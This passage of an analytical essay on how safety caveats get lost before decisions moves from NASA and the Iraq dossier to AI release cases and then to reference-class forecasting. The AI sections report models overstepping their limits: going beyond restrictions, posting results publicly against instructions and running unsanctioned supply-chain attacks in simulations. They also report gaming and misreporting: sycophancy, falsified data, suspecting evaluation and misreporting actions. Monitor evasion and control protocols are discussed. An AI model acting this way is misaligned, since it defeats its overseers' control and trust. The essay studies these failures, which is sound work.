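Columbia is only partly a case of optimism drift, because the engineers themselves had concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the flight. Even a perfect summary would have repeated that mistake. But Ham would also have learned from it how little the analysis could establish, which was a good reason to get the photographs.

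### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior officials who assess raw intelligence for the government. Their assessments usually contained many caveats about reliability and missing information, but Salon (2004) reported that the published dossier did not. Lord Butler, who led an official review in 2004, concluded that the dossier's language might have left readers with the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case" (quoted in RFE/RL, 2004). He called the loss of the JIC's warnings a serious weakness.

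Ministers could read the classified assessments with their caveats, but the public and most members of parliament had only the dossier. In this case, many of the caveats disappeared after the judgment had reached the top of the organisation, when the government summarised it for everyone else. Butler noted that putting the JIC's name on the dossier gave it a "badge of objectivity". People outside an AI lab are in a similar position when they read a system card, because the evaluators' expertise lends weight to the conclusions but outsiders can't check the evaluators' notes.

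At least one caveat was already missing from the classified assessment, so even a minister who read it carefully would not have seen the limitation. The dossier claimed that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes. According to The Independent, Butler found that the JIC should not have used the intelligence behind this claim, even in its classified assessment, without stating what kind of weapon it was believed to refer to.

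Some of the intelligence was already wrong before the JIC assessed it. Britain's foreign intelligence service had no direct access to the source behind its main evidence for recently produced biological weapons. Butler found that the source's statements, when correctly reported, did not support the claim that Iraq had such weapons.

The judgment about Iraq's weapons became firmer in the direction that suited the people presenting it. According to the Acronym Institute, Butler found that the government had pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits" but that politicians had not deliberately distorted it. This isn't optimism drift in the strict sense, because the judgment was about a threat rather than a product awaiting release.

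British officials later added a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence to the front page of each assessment, according to a witness quoted in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the Chilcot report on the war. This puts the caveats on the same page as the main judgments, though a minister may still leave them out of a speech.

### Starliner, 2024

NASA handled a later decision differently. In June 2024 it launched two astronauts to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer testing thrusters and arguing about whether Starliner could safely take the astronauts home.

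NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, told The Space Review that when he asked people working on Starliner whether they had all the data they needed to make a good decision, most wanted a little more work done. Missing data had counted against the engineers who wanted to delay the Challenger launch, but this time it was a reason not to put people on the capsule. NASA officials said the final decision to bring Starliner back empty was unanimous.

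The caution still seems justified, even though the spacecraft landed safely that September. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that another part of its propulsion system failed on the way down, and that it landed without the full set of backups that NASA expects.

When NASA released the report of its own Starliner investigation in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware. He also said that Starliner should not have carried a crew when it did, according to the news site KQ2. NASA admitted that it had let its wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts "influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission". Michigan Public (2026) reported findings of "overly risk-tolerant" leadership and schedule pressure. Staff described shouting in meetings,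 and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that colleagues berated safety engineers with their microphones muted and ignored dissenting views.

Even the label for the incident was too mild at first. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman said one of NASA's mistakes was not declaring a Type A mishap, its most serious category, from the beginning. The category covers any mishap that costs more than $2 million, and this one cost about a hundred times that. Isaacman took over in December 2025 and was judging decisions made under earlier administrators, which probably made it easier for him to be blunt.

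NASA reached a cautious decision despite a process that treated some dissenters badly. It had advantages that the Challenger engineers lacked. The thruster failures were obvious to everyone, the capsule was safely docked, and another company's spacecraft could bring the astronauts home. NASA also had months to decide instead of one night. An AI lab with an unreleased model usually has time too, unless it has already promised a launch date.

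### How often a lost caveat does no harm

The officials who testified about Challenger already knew how the flight had ended. The launch director told the commission he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers were against launching. They may be right, but the night before the launch, when nobody had died, they would have found it much less alarming to hear that a contractor had been worried and then changed its mind.

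Inquiries also start from disasters, so we cannot learn from them how often a caveat disappears and nothing bad happens. Before the Challenger disaster, Mulloy waived the launch constraint for six flights without the top officials' knowledge, and all six returned safely. After the sixth, leaving the constraint out of the briefing must have looked like a sensible way to save time.

Hardly anyone funds inquiries into successful launches, so it is hard to know how much lost caveats matter in general. Suppose an important caveat goes missing before 80% of all launches. Investigators would then find a missing caveat before about 80% of disasters, even if missing caveats had caused none of them. To learn whether caveats go missing more often before disasters, they would have to examine safe launches just as thoroughly.

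The Challenger evidence is stronger than a correlation, because the missing warning named the part that failed and the conditions in which it failed. Still, NASA could not have kept its executives better informed by sending them every such warning. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, by 2003 the shuttle programme was tracking 4,222 hazards in its most critical categories and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them.

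AI labs could collect better evidence than these inquiries or the surveys of project managers provide. A lab can keep the evaluators' notes and the executive's briefing for every release and compare them, whether or not anything went wrong.

### Summaries written by AI

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), the philosophers Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the original, as when "the treatment was effective in this study" becomes "the treatment is effective". The models included ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

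Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in summaries written by people (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The same kind of edit would do real damage in a safety report, as in the invented example where "no failures in 200 attempts" became "safeguards are robust". A language model has no career or launch bonus at stake. If it still drops the limits of a finding, then removing people's personal motives for optimism would not be enough to keep the caveats in.

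These results carry over only so far, because the models summarized scientific papers rather than safety evaluations. The models are also all well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages may be out of date. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so it would be a mistake to assume that better models have fixed the problem.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify whether staff may use AI to draft the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report. A lab that uses AI to draft such reports could check for lost caveats with fairly little effort by having the model summarize old test reports and asking the original evaluators to mark every claim in the summaries that goes beyond what they found.

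## What AI labs' release decisions show

No presidential commission investigates a bad AI release, so outsiders learn how a lab reached its decision mainly from the lab's own post-mortems and system cards, and partly from journalists and outside testers. Enough is public to reconstruct six cases since April 2025, at least roughly, and five of them are from OpenAI.

A lab's safety process can fail in three ways:

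- The tests miss the problem, so nobody has a warning to pass on.
- A warning reaches the people who decide, but they give more weight to other evidence.
- Somebody has a warning, but it never reaches the people who decide.

Optimism drift can explain why a warning never reached the people deciding on a release, or why other evidence outweighed a warning that someone had already softened. It doesn't explain a problem the tests missed, because the evaluators' own report was already wrong. It also doesn't explain an executive's decision, perhaps a bad one, to release a model after reading a warning that nobody had softened.

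To tell these kinds of failure apart with confidence, you would need the evaluators' notes, every draft of the reports and the executive's final briefing. No lab appears to have published all of these for any release, so nobody outside the labs can directly observe drift toward optimism. The public record can still show which kind of failure is more likely in each case.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

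On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's fairly candid post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, the new version did well on automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The unfavourable evidence came from expert staff who spend time with each new model to get a feel for it, a process OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about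 its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

Some experts had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update that had done well in automated evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was giving these results more weight than the experts' "vibe checks".

Users' approval in the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because people often like being flattered, so a sycophantic model would be likely to do well. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the part of the training that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

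An example with invented numbers shows how much the testers' unease should have counted. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and that users like 80% of updates whether or not they have one. The A/B test then provides no information about the problem. If testers feel that something is off with 60% of the bad updates and 15% of the good ones, their unease raises the chance of a serious problem from 10% to about 31%, even when users like the update.

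Launching at 31% isn't obviously unreasonable when the company can withdraw an update in about a day. But another week of testing would have had little downside, and some people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

This was partly a failure of testing. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, so the people approving the update had no test results on it. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process.

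The testers' specific unease reached the decision-makers, who gave more weight to the good numbers. The post-mortem refers to the decision-makers only as "we", and it does not give the number of uneasy testers or quote what they wrote. The testers may have written that the model was slightly off, or they may have written something stronger that a manager softened, which would make this a case of drift. Outsiders cannot check which happened.

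The testers were also at a procedural disadvantage. The evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. A tester with a vague worry about the model's personality therefore had to argue against launching a model that had passed all the required tests, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was not ready. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

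### Failures that appeared only in use

In 2026, OpenAI began limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work on a single task for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published that July, reports that earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and it sometimes found a way around the restriction. Once, it posted its results on a public website after its user had told it to post them only on the company's internal chat.

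The existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, so OpenAI paused access to the model. The company turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. OpenAI says that when it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

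OpenAI is the only source for this account. It chose which incidents to describe, judged their severity, and did not quantify "considerably more". But it volunteered an embarrassing story, and nothing in its account suggests that an evaluator had predicted the problem and been ignored.

So the tests missed the problem, and better reporting would not have fixed that. Even in a perfectly faithful summary, the executive would have read that the model had passed its evaluations, which was true. One caveat that could have helped is that OpenAI had designed those evaluations for models doing shorter tasks. It is similar to the caveat about Crater, the damage model in the Columbia case. An evaluator can write such a caveat before anything has gone wrong, because it requires knowing only what the tests cover.

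The 2026 breach of Hugging Face also began with a misjudgment. Constantin reported that OpenAI had underestimated the unreleased model responsible and wasn't monitoring it.

OpenAI said in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. A company with limited computing power has to set such priorities, but these depended on an estimate of how capable each model was. If OpenAI underestimated a model, it would monitor that model less and be less likely to discover the mistake.

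This looks like another case in which the company's assessment was wrong from the start. It wasn't a failed release decision, because nobody was deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI didn't say in its August account whether any employee had argued for wider monitoring before the breach. If someone had, this case would belong in a different category, because the company would have rejected the warning or lost track of it.

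OpenAI has since changed the burden of proof for continuing work after an alarm. When its new monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

### What outside testers found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after concluding that it had Critical cyber capabilities. *Path to Astra* had earlier said that OpenAI's safeguards had to cover two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions.

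The summary at the front of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and as stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". Two tests supported this. In the first, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and simulated how each model would have continued them. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In the second, OpenAI let the models find a message board containing unauthorised instructions. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

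The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had tested Astra before its release and got a less reassuring result. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in which it appeared to have accidental internet access. Other AI models simulated everything it interacted with, so it could not do real damage. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Some of these runs involved supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. When AISI stated the limits of the exercise more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

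OpenAI printed these findings in section 8.8 of the system card, so it had them when it released the model. But someone who read only the summary would learn that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, without learning that a government tester had seen it go outside that scope in one run out of eight.

AISI published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), on 28 September. It adds that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than Sol or GPT-5.5. The card's section on AISI's tests doesn't include this comparison, and AISI may not have finished the comparison before the release. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a higher figure than the card, presumably because it covers a different set of runs.

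The two sets of results don't have to conflict, because Astra could behave better than Sol on ordinary coding work and worse on hard cyber exercises where earlier attempts have failed. AISI had also switched off the classifiers meant to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. Astra often considered in its written reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the world. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, was still concerned because the model "still attacks, including targets it stated were real".

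Doubts about whether the model detected that it was being tested apply just as much to good results. Apollo Research, another outside tester, looked for deception and sabotage. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning included statements that it might be under evaluation. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

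OpenAI put some of the bad news prominently in the card's summary. It said that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's, and that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. Later in the card, OpenAI explains that it was still confident in releasing the model because its alignment evaluations showed Astra was more likely to respect restrictions. By its own account, then, OpenAI judged that the alignment results outweighed the warning about monitoring, but AISI's findings complicated those results.

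Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caveat to the card's alignment section that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company deserves some credit for adding this and for keeping a public log of its changes. But the caveat came too late to inform the release decision, and it is a general point about testing that OpenAI could have included before the launch.

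This case shows that a document this long can contain a caveat but omit it from the part that busy people read. It doesn't prove that drift occurred inside OpenAI, because the summary was for the public and the chief executive may have seen AISI's results in full.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, the day AISI published its findings, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and OpenAI confirmed this. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026)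 reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

This case is the best public evidence that a warning can reach an AI lab's leaders and stop a release. Heeding the warning was expensive for OpenAI, which had expected the model to power ChatGPT and Codex within weeks. The news came out the day before its developer conference, and Jackson noted that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

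Unlike the GPT-4o testers' unease, the warning was a measured result on two named evaluations, and it could be compared with the previous model's results. OpenAI's evaluators could therefore quantify their concern, which Roger Boisjoly could not do before the Challenger launch. Because their evidence was quantitative, the decision does not test the company's promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence alone.

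Customers would also have noticed the problem. People who pay for an agent don't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did, so safety and commercial interests were roughly aligned in this case. A harder test would be a warning about harm to people who aren't customers, such as a small chance that the model would help someone build a weapon.

Even when one warning reaches an executive, many others may not. In the hypothetical calculation with three levels of management, about a third of warnings reached the executive.

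It's also unclear which standard the model failed to meet. If the standard was its predecessor's performance, OpenAI was guarding against releasing a worse model, which is sensible but doesn't address problems the predecessor already had. GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, and AISI had just found that it had trouble staying in scope too.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI. The Journal broke the story, but Jain gave the reasons. Jackson's article attributes the decision to the company as a whole, so it's unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against the release or whether the chief executive had to overrule anyone. Jackson pointed out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, anticipating the suspicion that the decision was a publicity stunt to make the model sound impressive.

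Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but was alarmed that the decision was OpenAI's to make. The company has a financial interest in having the best model on the market, and its competitors may be less careful when they see a chance to get ahead. Jackson also argued that OpenAI had not earned blind trust, citing repeated failures to secure its models internally. According to Jackson, OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell officials that its agents had accessed Australian government medical data. Jackson wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

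This criticism is largely separate from the question of drift. A regulator also reads summaries, and NASA's reports drifted even though it is a government agency. But a regulator would not lose revenue from a delay, so at least one person in the reporting chain would have less reason to hope that the model was ready.

### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's early 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is the closest thing to a public record of one judgment changing between documents. The company had to decide whether the model could automate AI research. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant automated tests that the scores were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

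The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what happened to the answers, which in paraphrase changed as follows:

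1. The first responses: "Eleven people think it is unlikely. Five gave other answers."
2. After Anthropic contacted the five: "Fifteen people think it is unlikely. One never answered the question directly."
3. Anthropic's risk report: "None of the participants thought the model met the threshold."
4. The risk report's conclusion: "The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low."

Anthropic explained the first change in the model's system card, which disclosed the five answers. It said these respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become less impressed with the model on reflection. Asking people what they meant is a way of gathering evidence, but Anthropic asked only those whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too.

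Suppose each of the 16 people had a 25% chance (an invented figure) of reversing their answer if someone asked them about it. Contacting only the five who gave worrying answers would leave 3.75 worrying answers on average. Contacting all 16 would leave 6.5, because some of the reassuring answers would also change. Checking only the worrying answers therefore makes the result more favourable, even if nobody applies any pressure.

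METR considered the follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It was more worried about how broad the answer categories were. Fifteen people who all thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as fifteen who thought it was one in a thousand, so the survey could not establish that the risk was very low.

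METR also objected to the wording. One survey table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see", a phrase that might encourage people not to see them. The risk report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements mentioned in the survey question, which made the result sound slightly more favourable than it was.

The clearest loss of information was the change from "one never answered" to "none". METR wrote that Anthropic's sentence was not accurate and expected the company to correct it. The missing answer may not have been a warning, since Anthropic said that this person "was clearly answering something different". Still, a reader of the risk report would have believed that all 16 people had given a reassuring answer when only 15 had.

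Others had already criticised the survey based on the published system card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but agreed with another critic that the evidence looked "flimsy". He said groupthink and social pressure could influence the results when a company surveys its own employees about its own product.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence. It had its own test results, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. That record of public use did not exist yet when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published argument was too weak to support it, and an organisation that looks only at outcomes will never notice that kind of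 mistake.

This account depends less on the company than the others do, because METR saw the survey questions and other unpublished material. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it let METR publish without redactions.

### Why lost warnings are hard to find

Anthropic's survey is the only one of the six cases in which outsiders can see that an unfavourable answer disappeared, and it was one answer out of 16. This does not show that lost warnings are rare. OpenAI had to explain the GPT-4o update because users had noticed the problem, and a breach of another company's systems is hard to keep quiet. In the cases of the long-running model and GPT-6.1 Astra, the company caught the problem and acted. If a warning never reached an executive and the model then did no visible harm, the public would have no reason to ask about it,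 and the executive might not know there was anything to disclose.

OpenAI's prominence in these cases doesn't show that its process is worse than its competitors'. The six cases provide no evidence about release decisions at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and a lab that never published a post-mortem would look better than one that did. AISI links to accounts of models carrying out unsanctioned cyber activity during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and to an incident report of its own, but these describe how models behaved, not how executives weighed a warning.

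## Correcting forecasts with the record of similar cases

An executive who suspects that a safety report is too favourable usually can't tell from the report how far to discount it, but earlier reports may help. If a lab's teams have called twelve models ready and later had to take back three of those judgments, the executive has some evidence about the thirteenth model before seeing any of its test results. Railway and dam planners have corrected cost estimates in roughly this way for two decades. Many have found the method useful, though some project teams have evaded the correction.

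### The inside view and the outside view

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the cost, time and risk of one's own plans and to overestimate their benefits. They blamed the kind of information planners use. Planners who take the inside view forecast from the details of the project, such as its steps, its staff and foreseeable problems. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo developed this contrast in a 1993 paper on risk-taking.

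Kahneman had seen the difference for himself, as Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. He was on a team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel, and each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. He said about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and hardly anyone used the curriculum.

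The expert already knew all of this when he wrote down his first estimate. Similarly, an evaluator who has worked on ten releases may know how often a judgment of "ready" turned out to be wrong, but leave that out of a report on the eleventh because the report covers only that release.

Asking people about relevant past results before they make a forecast can reduce their optimism. New college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. When researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, that group's expectations were 20% lower, but still too high.

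Forecasts for large construction projects are usually too optimistic. In Flyvbjerg's data, the average cost overrun after inflation was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, and new railways carried about half the passengers that planners had forecast. The cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of transport projects had cost overruns.

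### From past outcomes to a corrected estimate

Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. A reference class is a set of completed, comparable cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to correct a new estimate. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport published guidance on the method by Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI. For a new railway, it works as follows:

1. Choose the class. Flyvbjerg and COWI used 46 completed rail projects, including metros, light rail and high-speed lines.
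2. Build the distribution of past outcomes. For each project, compare the final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, remove inflation, and put the overruns in order.
3. Choose an acceptable chance of overrun. A government paying for dozens of projects might accept 50%, because savings on some will pay for overruns on others. A city with one railway to build would want a lower figure.
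4. Read off the uplift, the percentage to add to the estimate. Half of the rail projects overran by 40% or less, so a planner who accepts an even chance of overrun adds 40%.

The past overruns already include the effects of bad ground, late designs and everything else that earlier planners failed to foresee, so nobody has to guess which problem will affect the new project. Flyvbjerg would let managers use a lower uplift only if they had evidence that they estimated significantly better than the people who ran the earlier projects.

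The first practical use came within months. A committee of the Scottish Parliament had asked the engineering firm Arup to review the plans for Line 2 of a new tram system in Edinburgh. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, gave a base cost of £255 million. The rail uplifts turn that into the following budgets:

| Acceptable chance of overrun | Rail uplift | Budget for Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
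| 50% | 40% | £357 million |
| 20% | 57% | £400 million |
| 10% | 68% | £428 million |
| 5% | 80% | £459 million |

The promoter had added only 25%, for a total of about £320 million, and most of the 46 rail projects had overrun by more than 25%. Arup concluded that the promoter's figure was optimistic. It thought even £400 million was probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at a later stage of planning than Line 2. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the forecast led to a re-evaluation of the proposal.

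### How the Edinburgh planners avoided the correction

The plan changed, so comparing the £400 million with the tram's final cost would be misleading. By December 2007 the first phase was a route from the airport to Newhaven, with a base cost of £449 million. The funding request in the final business case was £498 million. Applying the same uplifts to the base cost would have given a budget of £629 million for a 50% chance of overrun, £705 million for a 20% chance and £754 million for a 10% chance.

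*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) traces how the correction disappeared. In 2005 the planners classed the tram as a "standard" civil engineering project. That class came from an older government study, consisted of three road projects, and had a highest uplift of 44%. The planners then cut the 44% to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks, although nobody could know before construction whether that management would work.

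From 2006 the planners applied no uplift. They relied on their own risk analysis, in which experts judged the likelihood and cost of each risk and a computer simulation combined the judgments. They concluded that an allowance of 15% gave them 90% confidence of staying within budget. Based on the reference class of rail projects, the same confidence required an allowance of 68%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier think the analysis probably increased the optimism, because it relied on the same people's judgment and gave the result a reassuring confidence level.

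The planners had some support from official guidance, which at the time let projects at a late stage of design reduce the uplift to 6% once they had analysed their own risks. Government reviewers also called the company's risk monitoring "impressive". But Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, had said that an earlier allowance of 12% looked optimistic. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* also describes a suggestion to add £25 million in case the unfinished designs changed. One of the people responsible for the budget responded, "ALARM BELLS ALL OVER THE PLACE, WHAT ADDITIONAL £25 M???" The planners had set aside about £11.5 million for the risk of moving pipes and cables, and that work alone overran by about £50 million.

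The tram opened in 2014, three years late, and stopped at York Place, well short of Newhaven. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* gives the inquiry's best estimate of the cost as £835.7 million. The Independent reported that this total includes borrowing, compensation and outstanding claims, so it is not comparable with the budgets above. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% after inflation. On their measure, the 40% uplift would have been too small, but the 57% uplift, which left a 20% chance of overrun, would just have been enough. But this was for a shorter line than planned. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* puts the expected final cost of the whole route to Newhaven at more than £1,043 million, against an original £545 million.

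One tram line cannot show whether the method is accurate. Even a perfect forecast with a 20% chance of overrun will fail one time in five, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out. Edinburgh is better evidence of how a team can escape a correction that it doesn't like. It can pick a friendlier class, or claim credit for precautions that nobody has tested, or replace the record with its own estimate at an impressive level of confidence. An AI team could do all of these without anyone lying. (Flyvbjerg also had a stake in the matter, since he gave evidence to the inquiry about planners who had stopped using his own method.)

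### Whether the corrected forecasts are more accurate

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) provides the most direct test. It covers 39 large British transport projects approved after the method became mandatory. Their average cost overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier government-commissioned study of 50 public projects. Planners had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects did. In the United States, where planners used simulations without a reference class and aimed for a 70% chance, only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

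These figures are encouraging, but they overstate how well the method works. Of the 39 British projects, 35 were roads, which tend to overrun less than other projects, while the earlier study covered many kinds of public procurement. Park left out cancelled projects, which probably included some of the worst. If each British project had a 50% chance of staying within budget, at least 24 of the 39 would do so about one time in ten, so the 62% could easily be luck. The American shortfall is much harder to attribute to chance. Individual British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so an uplift that is right on average can be badly wrong for a particular project.

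The uplifts have also changed. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) enlarged the rail class from 46 projects to 355. The uplift that leaves an even chance of overrun fell from 40% to 19%, but the uplift that leaves a 20% chance rose slightly, from 57% to 60%. The typical rail project therefore overran by much less than the old class had suggested, but bad overruns were about as large as before.

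This makes the verdict on Edinburgh's Line 2 look less secure. The promoter's 25% allowance was well below the median overrun in the old class, but it is above the median in the new one. A forecaster using the new, larger class would have said of the same tram that the £320 million was more likely than not to hold, at least if the project was ready to build. Based on only the 18 British projects in the new class, the allowance would be 12% for an even chance of an overrun and 68% for a 20% chance. The consultancy that produced the update built on Flyvbjerg's own database, so the update is not an independent check.

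*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference-class forecasting with two common alternatives, computer simulation and earned value management, which extrapolates from a project's spending and progress so far. Reference-class forecasting did best for both cost and time, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. The cost comparison also used data from a single construction project, according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025). Batselier and Vanhoucke reached a similar result in 2017 with 23 projects.

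Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive results for the method, with some exceptions. One researcher followed a Danish project worth billions of kroner and concluded that the method had not improved its estimates. Iceland's road agency had little to gain from it, perhaps because its forecasts were already fairly accurate. A study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall economic benefit. A lab could run into the same problem if it held back every model that resembled ones with a worrying record. The review's doubts are more persuasive because Cantarelli had co-written the 2018 defence of the method with Flyvbjerg.

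### Objections, and Flyvbjerg's replies

The 2018 paper was a reply to two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who had described the research on overruns with words like "myths" and "fake news". Flyvbjerg and colleagues accused them in turn of statistical ineptitude. Apart from the insults, the two sides have some real disagreements.

Critics say that the choice of class is arbitrary. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that they include every project with valid and comparable data, and never drop one because its overrun was extreme. This stops forecasters from picking favourable cases within a class, but not from picking a favourable class, as the Edinburgh planners did. There is also no perfect class. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects to learn from, so the results became less reliable.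 Forecasters also have to decide where in the class the new project belongs. According to the 2004 guidance, quoted in a University of Oxford briefing on the tram's later extension, this step is itself open to optimism bias.

A related worry is that old projects are a poor guide when conditions change. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the bias has been constant across 86 years of data, despite enormous changes in engineering. That is a good answer for railways, but there are not even ten years of data on frontier models.

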